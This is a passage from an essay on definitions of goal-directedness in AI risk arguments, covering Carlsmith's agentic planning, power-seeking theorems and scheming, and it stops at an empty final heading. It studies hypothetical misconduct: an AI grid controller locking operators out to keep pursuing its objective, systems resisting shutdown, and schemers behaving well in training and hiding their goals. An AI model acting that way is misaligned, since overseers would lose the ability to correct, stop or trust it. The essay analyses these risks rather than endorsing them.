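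If the rules change so that giving checkmate loses the game, the table will go on giving checkmate, like the noughts and crosses table in Shah's example. AlphaZero will avoid giving checkmates that its search finds, if someone puts the new rule into that search. But it evaluates positions with a network trained under the old rules, so it will still steer toward positions that used to be good. It adapts better than the table, though not nearly as well as a person would.

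*Discovering Agents* describes a test of this kind and presents it as an improvement on the method of Orseau and colleagues, partly because it better handles systems that do the best thing by accident. The table fails this test on its own but, like the thermostat, may pass when considered together with the process that produced it.

Which verdict on the lookup table is more useful depends on whether circumstances will change. A lookup table that copied a dangerous planner would be just as dangerous in every situation it covered, and people who applied a behavioural criterion would correctly recognise the danger. To predict what would happen in other situations, they would need to know that it was a lookup table.

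### How to choose a definition

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to deriving tests from the literature. He preferred to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and wrote: "If there is no such definition, great! Those arguments are wrong then." He also asked why the review had left out what he saw as the obvious definition. In that definition, the typical goal-directed system represents a possible state of the world, compares plans for reaching it and follows one. Other systems count if they are relevantly similar. He liked that this makes people ask what the similarity has to be relevant to. Later that year, he and Kumar defined planning in much the same words.

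Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition makes the arguments work. Shimi thought it would be better to formalise the cluster of ideas people already had in mind, and then see whether the arguments held for it. Shimi expected them to hold, but would take their failure as strong evidence that they fail in general. Kokotajlo answered that trying and failing to find a definition that works would be even better evidence.

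In a follow-up post, Shimi described an attempt to work backward from Omohundro's arguments that AI systems will want to improve themselves and become more rational. Both arguments relied on the idea that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals. Shimi concluded that this was the same intuition the review was meant to make precise, so working backward had gained nothing.

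Kokotajlo still worried that testing definitions against intuitions would eliminate some that work for the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search but not rule definitions out. Shimi agreed that a definition need not fit all the intuitions if it worked for the arguments, which removed much of the disagreement.

Shah agreed that the five tests describe what people mean by goal-directedness, but doubted that all of them matter for risk, singling out explainability. He said he would choose whichever definition made the risk argument work best. The review had already argued that if a system behaves as our intuitions about goals predict, we can put more trust in scenarios about it. That doesn't make the system more dangerous, and the review acknowledged that a system nobody can explain might be just as harmful.

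Kokotajlo's method can establish which property an argument needs, but not that any real system will have it. It also makes it easy to cheat by building the conclusion into the definition. If "goal-directed" means "seeks power whenever it can", then goal-directed systems seek power by definition, but we have learned nothing about what people will build. A definition chosen this way is useful only if there are separate reasons to expect AI systems to meet it. Failing to find a definition would also be weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's remark suggests, since the right one may not have occurred to anyone.

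Shimi's method can show what people mean by a word and catch definitions that get clear cases wrong, but it can't show that the property the word names is dangerous. If the arguments for danger fail under the resulting definition, they may still hold for some property that the shared intuitions leave out.

The result also depends on which literature one reads. Without the alignment writers, Shimi, Campolo and Collman would have had no test of far-sightedness. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also takes its criteria from recurring themes in earlier work, but requires planning in several steps and excludes systems without memory. AlphaGo's policy network fits the intentional stance well but would not qualify, because it doesn't look ahead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, includes a scale for purpose based partly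 on American case law on intent. A system that can restate its goal but is easily redirected scores only 1 on this scale. None of the five tests from 2021 measures how hard a system is to redirect.

Philosophers have been trying for much longer to turn intuitions about goals into a definition. Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that attempts to define goal-directedness by what a system would do in other circumstances tend to be trivial, circular or open to counterexamples. Shah's utility function is an example of triviality. A circular definition might be that a system has a goal if it would do whatever it believed would achieve the goal, as long as it still wanted to. Tugby finds that philosophers have had much the same trouble defining dispositions, such as fragility.

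Ngo doubted that agency has a fundamental definition any more than tables or democracy do. He preferred to treat it as a loose cluster of traits and ask which were worth including. For AI safety, he would look for traits that contribute a lot to danger but little to a system's usefulness, and design training to prevent them. On this approach, a definition doesn't have to settle every odd case, but someone has to show that the chosen traits contribute to danger. Shimi accepted most of this and gave up the sharp distinction between working forward from intuitions and backward from risk arguments. But Shimi thought nobody yet understood the traits well enough to design such training, and still expected that finding a core definition and adapting it would be the quickest way to get there.

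## Carlsmith's 2021 premise: agentic planning and strategic awareness

A few months after the literature review appeared, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose a definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) in much the way Kokotajlo had recommended. He wanted to identify the kind of thinking a system must do before the usefulness of power can affect its behaviour. He made this kind of thinking part of the first premise of his argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he tried to make the argument without relying on utility functions.

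The argument has six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The percentages are the rough probabilities Carlsmith gave each premise in 2021.

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
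4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10% in May 2022.

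A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The other two properties in the first premise, agentic planning and strategic awareness, serve the same purpose as "goal-directed" in earlier arguments.

### The two definitions

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes plans to achieve objectives, bases them on models of the world, and carries them out. Carlsmith's central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Planning of this kind has two parts:

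(a) The traveller has a model that connects actions to outcomes. Booking the 8 a.m. flight would get them there by lunchtime, and driving would take several days.

(b) The traveller chooses the action whose predicted outcome best meets their own criteria, such as a low price and arriving in time for a meeting.

A weather model has something like (a) but not (b), because it predicts outcomes without choosing anything. Writing a plan isn't enough either. Given a text that begins by promising an excellent business plan, GPT-3 may produce one, but it doesn't qualify unless it selects its words to achieve something. Ngo's hypothetical system from the debate with Yudkowsky, which writes plans for imaginary situations, would fail for the same reason. But a system that only answers questions can be an agentic planner if it chooses its answers for their effects.

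An agentic planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. It overlaps with Ngo's self-awareness but requires more, since a system could know that it is part of the world and still know very little about money, computers or the people who operate it.

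### What a planner doesn't need

Carlsmith also lists features that an agentic planner need not have. He says that some of these items respond to Drexler and to Hubinger and colleagues. The table shows which earlier proposals the other items relate to.

| Not required | Proposal it answers | A planner that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| An explicitly represented objective function | Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser | A traveller with no formula for a good holiday |
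| Maximising expected utility | The coherence arguments that Shah criticised | Someone whose preferences between fruits go in a circle |
| Long-term objectives | Scale, one of Ngo's six abilities | A system that plans only today's deliveries |
| Simple objectives | Fernandez's and Kosoy's penalties for complicated goals | A system whose goal has hundreds of exceptions |
| The same objectives in all circumstances | Coherence, another of Ngo's abilities | Someone who wants different things at work and at home |
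| Planning all the time | Barnett's doubt that people are optimisers | A prisoner who works on his escape for an hour a day |
| Being easy to recognise as a planner | Barnett's view that an explicit objective must be easy to extract | A network whose planning nobody has detected |
| Being one system rather than many | Drexler's separate services | A company run by specialised programs |
| Self-improvement, direct action in the world or open-ended goals | Drexler's contrast between services and agents | A system that plans how to answer one question and then stops |

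The definition drops the requirement that we can recognise a planner, so it describes what planning is without providing a test for it. This is reasonable because a system could plan even if we had no way to detect it, just as people had livers before anyone could examine one.

Carlsmith's answer to Drexler is the most developed. He imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four programs. The first predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and the second generates plans that the first predicts will do well. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. No single program has the objective of maximising earnings within the limits the judges would accept, but together the four form an agentic planner that does.

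Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought the difference between one unified system and a network of many might matter much more than the report suggests. In his view, if the danger comes from how the parts interact, keeping humans involved at certain points is a more promising safeguard, and large institutions may be a better comparison than human minds. Carlsmith was also unsure. He observed that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by treating it as a very big human would often be wrong.

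### How close is close enough?

Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if what it does is close enough to (a) and (b) to justify predicting its behaviour as though it did both. He doesn't try to settle the dispute over whether humans "actually" use a world model to select actions by their outcomes. He writes as if planners really do plan, because any remaining difference by assumption doesn't matter for prediction. In his summary of the report for the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021), Shah called the definition very broad and noted that it includes humans, even though human thinking is probably not just a planning algorithm.

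Carlsmith's criterion sounds like Dennett's intentional stance, with "plans" in place of "beliefs and desires". If it is, the criterion is behavioural, and it will count a lookup table as a planner when the table behaves like one in every situation that matters.

Carlsmith's verdicts on particular systems fit this reading only in part. He counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, as an agentic planner, along with AlphaZero, AlphaGo and, as far as he knew, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and randomly twitching robots. Katja Grace often uses the forest fire as an example because a fire brings about the same kind of result fairly reliably and so meets many proposed definitions of agency. The thermostat was a borderline case for Dennett's approach, but Carlsmith excludes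 it because of how it works, since it does nothing close enough to using a model of the world in pursuit of the outcomes it causes.

In 2021, Carlsmith found it unclear whether AlphaStar or a system like GPT-3 engaged in agentic planning. AlphaStar followed complex and flexible strategies through long games of StarCraft, but it might have done so without representing their long-term consequences. A system like GPT-3 might plan while it produces text, and the text need not reveal whether it does. Both systems had already produced plenty of observable behaviour, so if observed behaviour were all that mattered, Carlsmith should have been able to reach a verdict. He lacked knowledge of their internal workings, or of what they would do in untested circumstances.

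Carlsmith had another reason not to infer planning from success at a task. People have often claimed that AI will need some ability for a task because humans use that ability, and his impression was that these claims have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, managed with much less understanding of what is going on than one might have expected driving to require. He thought they lacked strategic awareness, because they combined a sparse map of the route with short-term predictions of the traffic. AlphaGo lacks it too, since its model covers only the Go board.

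The exchange with Garfinkel shows most clearly that Carlsmith thought of planning as a process. In the Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel treated planning as using a simulation to improve a policy, so he doubted that a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once and in one direction, could plan after training, however large it was. Carlsmith answered that such a network might simulate the results of several actions during that pass and choose its output accordingly. For Carlsmith, a system must decide what to do by modelling the effects of its actions, which Dennett's criterion does not require.

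Carlsmith's criterion describes a process, and uses prediction to set how closely a system has to match it. Like Dennett's account, it doesn't specify which situations the predictions have to cover or how accurate they have to be. A table of AlphaZero's moves is close enough to a planner if the predictions only have to cover ordinary chess, but not if the rules may change. Kumar and Kokotajlo's phrase "relevantly similar" leaves the same details unspecified.

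At least three of the twelve reviewers listed in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) wanted more clarity about planning or strategic awareness. Garfinkel later suggested that a planner should make better decisions when it has more time to think, even if it learns nothing new from experience. AlphaGo passes this test only when it uses search, because its network alone answers after a fixed number of steps. The test is usable, but Carlsmith didn't adopt it as a requirement. A system that runs the same small number of simulations before each decision would fail the test but still be a planner in his sense.

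### From planning to power

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. Stealing from the company would be misaligned behaviour in an employee, while giving a bad presentation would be a mistake.

Misaligned behaviour can be harmful without threatening humanity. In Carlsmith's example, an AI runs an electrical grid that should supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This harms the people in town B, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep control of anything, so its operators can step in and correct it.

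Carlsmith's version of the instrumental convergence thesis is that a system like this will, by default, also seek power in some circumstances if it pursues its flawed objective through planning with strategic awareness. By power he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. The inference goes as follows:

1. In some situation, the system is making plans for an objective that its designers did not intend.
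2. Gaining or keeping power in that situation would help to achieve the objective.
3. The model the system plans with represents this fact.
4. The system chooses between plans by how well their predicted outcomes meet the objective.
5. So we should expect the system to seek power in that situation, unless something prevents it.

Suppose a storm will last 10 hours, and the grid system's objective is to maximize the hours in which all the electricity goes to town A. The operators will try to take back control after 2 hours. If the system lets them, it gets 2 hours. If it tries to lock them out, with a 50% chance of success, the expected total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 hours. It will therefore try to lock them out, although nobody gave it the objective of staying in control.

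Power is useful by definition, but gaining it takes effort, so the second step isn't true by definition. Garfinkel gave the example of a couch potato who spends most days at home playing video games. This person makes plans, such as when they consider going to the gym and decide against it, and knows what power is good for, yet shows no sign of wanting to seize any. Carlsmith replied in the Open Philanthropy review that the couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. In the report, he wrote that most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they will cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount.

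The same is true of the grid system. If it had only a 10% chance of locking the operators out, and a failed attempt made them take over at once, it could expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 hour and would do better to let them in after 2 hours. Agentic planning and strategic awareness are therefore not enough for power-seeking, which also depends on what the system can do and how well people have protected themselves. Carlsmith's answer to the couch potato example was that the worrying case is one who is far better than any human at science, hacking and persuasion, and for whom many kinds of power would be easy to gain.

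Carlsmith presents the thesis as an empirical claim about most systems of this kind, and allows for exceptions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough for Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith has recast his 2021 argument in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*.

### Removing one condition at a time

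One way to find out which parts of goal-directedness the argument needs is to take them away from the grid system one by one.

Without a world model, the system can't predict that locking the operators out would give it more hours, so the third step fails, and the fourth has no predictions to use. The system might still learn to lock them out by trial and error. When OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek, it rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and fix them in place. Carlsmith cites this as an early example of AI discovering that resources are useful, but notes that it's unclear how much planning was involved. Garfinkel pointed out that a chess program can likewise learn to protect its queen just by playing enough games.

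But a system that had to learn to seek power by trial and error would have to make early attempts, and somebody would notice them. Garfinkel compared it to a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Without a world model, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a system to seek power in a way it has never tried before, and to do so competently the first time.

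Now suppose the system has its world model back but doesn't select actions by their outcomes. It predicts that locking the operators out would bring 6 hours, but it follows a fixed rule to cut off town B in storms of this type. The fourth step fails because the prediction doesn't affect what the system does. Shah described an agent like this in 2018.

Garfinkel described a less extreme case in the Open Philanthropy review. Developers train an AI with human feedback and penalise anything close to violence, in many different situations. They also want it not to go through doors marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training environment has only one such door. The AI learns to avoid violence in general, but only that particular door. After deployment it goes through other fire exits, so it is misaligned, but it still rates violent plans very badly. Garfinkel saw no reason to think such systems would be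 rare.

This system may compare outcomes, but it also gives weight to the kind of action a plan involves. If the grid system subtracted 100 for locking anyone out, the plan to do so would score 6 − 100 = −94. Power-seeking would then no longer serve its objectives as a whole, and the second step would fail. Carlsmith agreed that objectives about how to act seem less closely connected to power-seeking than objectives about results, and that his definition covers both. He counted the possibility of training AI this way among his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system might find something close to what its training ruled out, such as freezing people after learning not to kill them. Developers also can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want their systems to do some of it, such as learning useful information.

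If the system lacks only strategic awareness, it still plans, but its model covers just the weather, the power lines and the demand for electricity. The model leaves out the operators, so it predicts 10 hours whether or not the system locks them out. The system therefore has no reason to lock them out, and the third step fails even if the system is an excellent planner. AlphaGo is in this position because it models only the game of Go, which doesn't include being switched off.

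It may be hard to keep a useful system in this state. Carlsmith noted that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system knows about its own situation, and that a system might infer strategically important facts from seemingly harmless ones. A system could instead understand power but never consider plans that involve seizing it. Training might well encourage this, because developers will penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. But this kind of planning struck Carlsmith as "a delicate dance", because it would have to keep skipping options that the system's own model shows to be useful.

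Removing the long horizon has a different effect, because the definition of agentic planning doesn't include one. If the grid system's objective covers only the first 2 hours, it gets those 2 hours whether or not it locks the operators out. It still chooses by outcomes, and its world model still includes what control would bring, but control no longer helps, so the second step fails. Later in the report, Carlsmith writes that the most typically dangerous systems have long-term objectives.

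Even quite a short horizon may be enough to make trying to lock the operators out worthwhile, though. If the grid system's objective covers the first 3 hours and a failed attempt still leaves it with 2, trying is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 hours, compared with 2 hours for not trying. Carlsmith also pointed out that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on the system's capabilities, and it will shrink as systems improve. Still, he thought short horizons might be easier to produce and check for than more detailed properties of a system's objectives.

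The argument does not depend on two of the features that Carlsmith declined to assume. The grid system's objective could be spread across millions of connections instead of written in a line of code, and all five steps would still hold. The system also does not have to maximise expected utility. It could be bad at probability and inconsistent about most things, as long as it ranks locking the operators out above letting them in. Because the argument assumes much less than Yudkowsky's coherent superintelligence, it is harder to refute with Shah's argument.

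### Could the concepts mislead?

Carlsmith called this part of the argument "one of my top candidates for ways that the abstractions employed might mislead". The inference works only if "agentic planning" and "strategic awareness" are strong enough to support the prediction in the last step. He said he had tried to define the terms so that such predictions would more or less follow, but that looser versions of the concepts might not support them.

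An argument about AI planners can fail if it uses a loose definition of planning in one step and a strict one in another. Suppose someone argues that businesses will want AI planners, citing the success of software that schedules deliveries, and then argues that planners resist being switched off. The scheduling software is a planner in the loose sense, but it may consider only routes and vans. To connect the two claims, they would have to show that businesses will want systems that plan in the strict sense, with options and models broad enough to include the people who run those systems.

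Building the prediction into the definition also makes the thesis harder to refute, which is the risk in Kokotajlo's method. If a system could gain from seizing power, is in a position to know this and still doesn't do it, a defender can always say that it wasn't planning closely enough to count. Carlsmith reduces this risk by giving separate reasons to expect agentic planners, chiefly that planning is useful for many of the tasks people want done. He also says that it would be a substantial source of comfort if this turned out to be false.

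In a footnote, Carlsmith uses a suggestion from Paul Christiano to try to avoid the concept of planning altogether. Suppose a system's behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we should expect this behaviour to generalise to a new circumstance. If seeking power there would promote the same type of outcome, we should expect the system to seek power. This version replaces a planning-based criterion with a behavioural one, since it does not require the system to have a world model or internal objectives.

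The argument now depends on whether the behaviour will generalise in that way. If the grid system has handled a thousand storms in training, and its developers penalised every visible attempt to interfere with the operators, its record fits "gets electricity to town A by whatever works" and "gets electricity to town A using only the switches" equally well. Carlsmith accepted that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker if training has selected for good results without it. He thought that how far such training can remove a system's tendency to seek power where power would be useful is much the same question as how easily training can produce planners that leave power-seeking out of their plans.

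Carlsmith still preferred the version of the premise that included planning. He imagined that AI systems that end up seeking power would do so because, while modelling the world to achieve their goals, they noticed that power would help. A system that has only learned which behaviour works would need some other reason to do something it had never done before.

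## What later power-seeking arguments assume about goals

Carlsmith based his 2021 argument on how a system plans. Other researchers returned to agents that maximise a reward function to try to show mathematically that power is useful. Shah had proved that any behaviour fits some utility function, so a system's having one does not rule out any behaviour. Researchers can still ask which behaviour is best for most reward functions, as Turner, Smith and colleagues did in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, completed in 2021), which Shah co-authored.

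### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues study Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent's action determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it switches off forever. If it turns right, it enters a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen, the garage or the garden and stay there. The robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it ends up matters.

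Suppose the four final states have the rewards 10, 7, 4 and 1, which can be arranged in 24 orders. In 6 of them, being off is worth 10, so the robot should turn left. In the other 18, or three quarters, one of the three rooms is worth 10, so turning right is optimal.

The general theorem is that if one set of final states contains a copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, and most environments have several other places where an agent can stay. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies for average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

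They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

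The definitions alone don't imply that optimal agents seek power in this sense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, a big railway station has trains to more places than a small one, but going there is a detour for someone who only wants to reach the next village.

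The theorem applies only to an agent that has a reward function, follows an optimal policy, and can fully observe a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also point out that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random.

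### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if rearranging its inputs, such as the rewards for different outcomes, can change the kind of outcome it produces.

Whenever the robot at the junction turns left, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen, the garage or the garden. Each swap sends the robot to a different room, so every ordering of the rewards that leads to shutdown is matched by three that don't. In general, if n different rearrangements redirect the agent from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as to the smaller. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as the swaps redirect it.

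Flint had applied retargetability to finished systems, such as a robot and a rolling ball. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea mainly to training. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets its player out of the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure elsewhere has no effect. Go-Explore, which explores much more thoroughly, can probably train players to go for whichever items bring the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will eventually produce systems that seek power in the real world.

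The condition is so weak that a robot choosing its final state at random also meets it, because the robot ends up in one of the three rooms three quarters of the time. This robot has no goal, and it wouldn't look for a key if someone locked the door to the hall. The theorem therefore shows that most settings lead away from shutdown, but not whether the system would resist it. Turner and Tadepalli try to connect the result to systems that would resist shutdown by suggesting that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, which they label as speculation.

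### Goals that training might produce

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, start from internally represented goals. They say a system plans towards such goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They considered also requiring the system to use an internal value, reward or utility function, as Hubinger and colleagues had in 2019, but decided against it because it is hard to specify what would qualify.

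Their clearest example is PlaNet, a program from 2018 that learns three models. One represents the current state of the world, one predicts the result of an action, and one estimates the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each and favours those with the highest estimated reward. If the reward model has learned to represent certain outcomes in the world, those outcomes are the program's goals. If the reward model is wrong, better predictions can make things worse, because the program will plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

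Ngo and colleagues treat the scope of a goal as separate from whether a system has goals. A broadly scoped goal applies over long periods, at large scales, to a wide range of tasks or in unprecedented situations. In 2020, Ngo had included scale among the six abilities that constitute goal-directedness. In the newer paper, a system can have goals that are not broad, and the argument for danger adds the assumption that some goals will be.

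One reason given for expecting broad goals is that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A more advanced system might similarly keep following instructions over much longer tasks than those in its training. Broad goals may also be simpler, since "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions until step 1,000". But a goal can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, so InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French is little evidence that a system's goals would extend over years.

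An endnote adds Yudkowsky's argument that more intelligent agents will come closer to maximising expected utility, which would be inconsistent with goals of limited scope. For example, an agent that is 99% sure it has succeeded could keep making bigger plans to raise the figure to 99.9%. In 2019 Ngo had recommended that people stop using coherence arguments like this one to predict real behaviour. The argument supports the case for broad goals, but the case doesn't depend on it.

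A long horizon can also stop training from removing a bad goal. Suppose a system has a preference for a forbidden action, and training removes this preference as soon as the system acts on it. If the system cares only about the present step, it will take the action and be corrected. But a system that cares about the next thousand steps, and knows that training ends after a hundred, can behave well until then and take the action nine hundred times afterwards. Training rewards the good behaviour, which reinforces the goal behind it.

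### Clean and messy goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility that an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such an AI a schemer. He puts the probability of this outcome at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation.

Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the system to get good results. An AI trained to collect gold coins might want coins only during the episode, or as many as possible over all time. Before the AI understands that it is in training, developers can test which goal it has by offering it fewer coins during the episode in exchange for more afterwards, and can penalise it for accepting. Once it understands, a schemer may refuse the offer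 to hide its goal.

It is also unclear what an AI would count as a long time. Carlsmith notes that a model may measure time in words produced or clicks. A model that has learned to finish its tasks within 100 clicks has not necessarily learned goals that extend only an hour ahead.

Carlsmith assumed that the AIs he discussed are goal-directed in a sense close to Dennett's intentional stance. He left open what produces their behaviour, and distinguished two possibilities. In clean goal-directedness, the system has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In messy goal-directedness, the behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and the system's goals are hard to separate from its beliefs or skills. Xu had counted only the clean kind as mechanistically goal-directed.

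The difference matters because training changes a network in tiny steps, each of which has to improve its results. Changing a goal that sits in a slot redirects the entire system, but if there is no slot, turning a harmless system into a schemer may require many coordinated changes. Carlsmith thinks a tiny adjustment to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family probably couldn't make him devote himself to the distant future. He doesn't rule out the equivalent in AI, because training often finds routes nobody would have predicted through a huge space of possible networks.

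A system with messy goals might also make them more coherent by reflecting on them. For example, an AI with various vague inclinations towards gold coins could conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible, forever. Some people have adopted very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. But others never reflect much, and many who do still choose to focus on the near future. Carlsmith worries that alignment researchers who care about the far future too easily assume that any rational mind would come to care about it too.

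### Planning, horizon and incentives

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) groups the conditions for a deliberate attempt to take over the world into agency, motivation and incentives. For agency, the system must be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand, it must stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider plans for taking over. For motivation, it must care about some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period to win power and then use it. The incentives must also favour the attempt overall. Most of Ngo's six abilities reappear in these conditions in some form.

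In 2021, Carlsmith used agentic planning to describe a kind of system, but in 2024 he asked whether planning drives a particular piece of behaviour. A language model might be able to write a plan for a burglary, yet summarise a report without comparing the consequences of the words it chooses. A test that shows a model can plan therefore doesn't establish that planning drives its behaviour in a given case.

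He also added a long horizon as a separate condition, which his 2021 definition had left out, and called it a weak point of the classic arguments. If developers train systems to make money over a year, that is a reason to expect the systems to care about the coming year, but not about the entire future.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation, though the time horizon of their goals is harder to judge. He saw no strong commercial reason to build AI with an unlimited horizon. But a system might acquire one by accident, for instance if it learned a version of "avoid harm" that included harm in the distant future.

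The same essay admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. It isn't enough that some part of a system's motivation gives it some reason to seek power, because what matters is how the attempt compares with the best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. A simple way to put his factors together is that she will try if

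p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > N,

where p is the probability of success, S the value of succeeding, F the value of failing, C how much she dislikes what she would have to do, and N the value of staying honest. Say that S is 100, F is −200, C is 20 and N is 50. With an 80% chance of success, stealing is worth 80 − 40 − 20 = 20, so she stays honest. If she couldn't fail and found a method that didn't trouble her conscience, it would be worth 100, and she would steal.

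The table compares what the arguments require of a system.

| Argument | Criterion for the relevant kind of system | Horizon | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about optimal policies | Maximises a reward function | Unlimited, for the result about shutdown | Which reward function a real system would have |
| Theorem about retargetable decisions | Behavioural: swapping inputs changes the outcome | Long enough for final outcomes to matter | Whether the system plans |
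| Internally represented goals | Planning-based: selects behaviour by predicted outcomes | Long, because the goals must be broad | Whether it stores an explicit objective |
| Scheming | Behavioural: treating it as pursuing goals predicts what it does | Beyond the training episode | Whether its goals are clean or messy |
| Conditions of 2024 and 2025 | Planning-based: planning drives the behaviour in question | Long enough to gain power and use it | Whether the incentives favour seeking power |

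None of them requires the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues had made part of their definition.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that people defend one claim about power and then rely on a much stronger one. The weakest claim, which he calls Goal Realization, is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

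Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit. Most people do pursue some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world, and most wouldn't want to even if they could succeed. Goal Pursuit therefore doesn't imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that an argument for existential risk needs.

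The power-seeking argument needs more than a misaligned AI, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It needs a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that getting more of it outweighs everything humans would lose. Thorstad thinks no known failure comes close to this. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system.

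Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why. This is good evidence against stories in which a superintelligent AI ruins the world by taking an instruction too literally, but weaker evidence about what such an AI would want. Ngo and colleagues point out that a system can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal, and an AI hiding its real goals would give the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad himself cites Tarsney (2025), among others, for the point that AI with misaligned goals may have reasons to deceive people about them.

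### Do the theorems close the gap?

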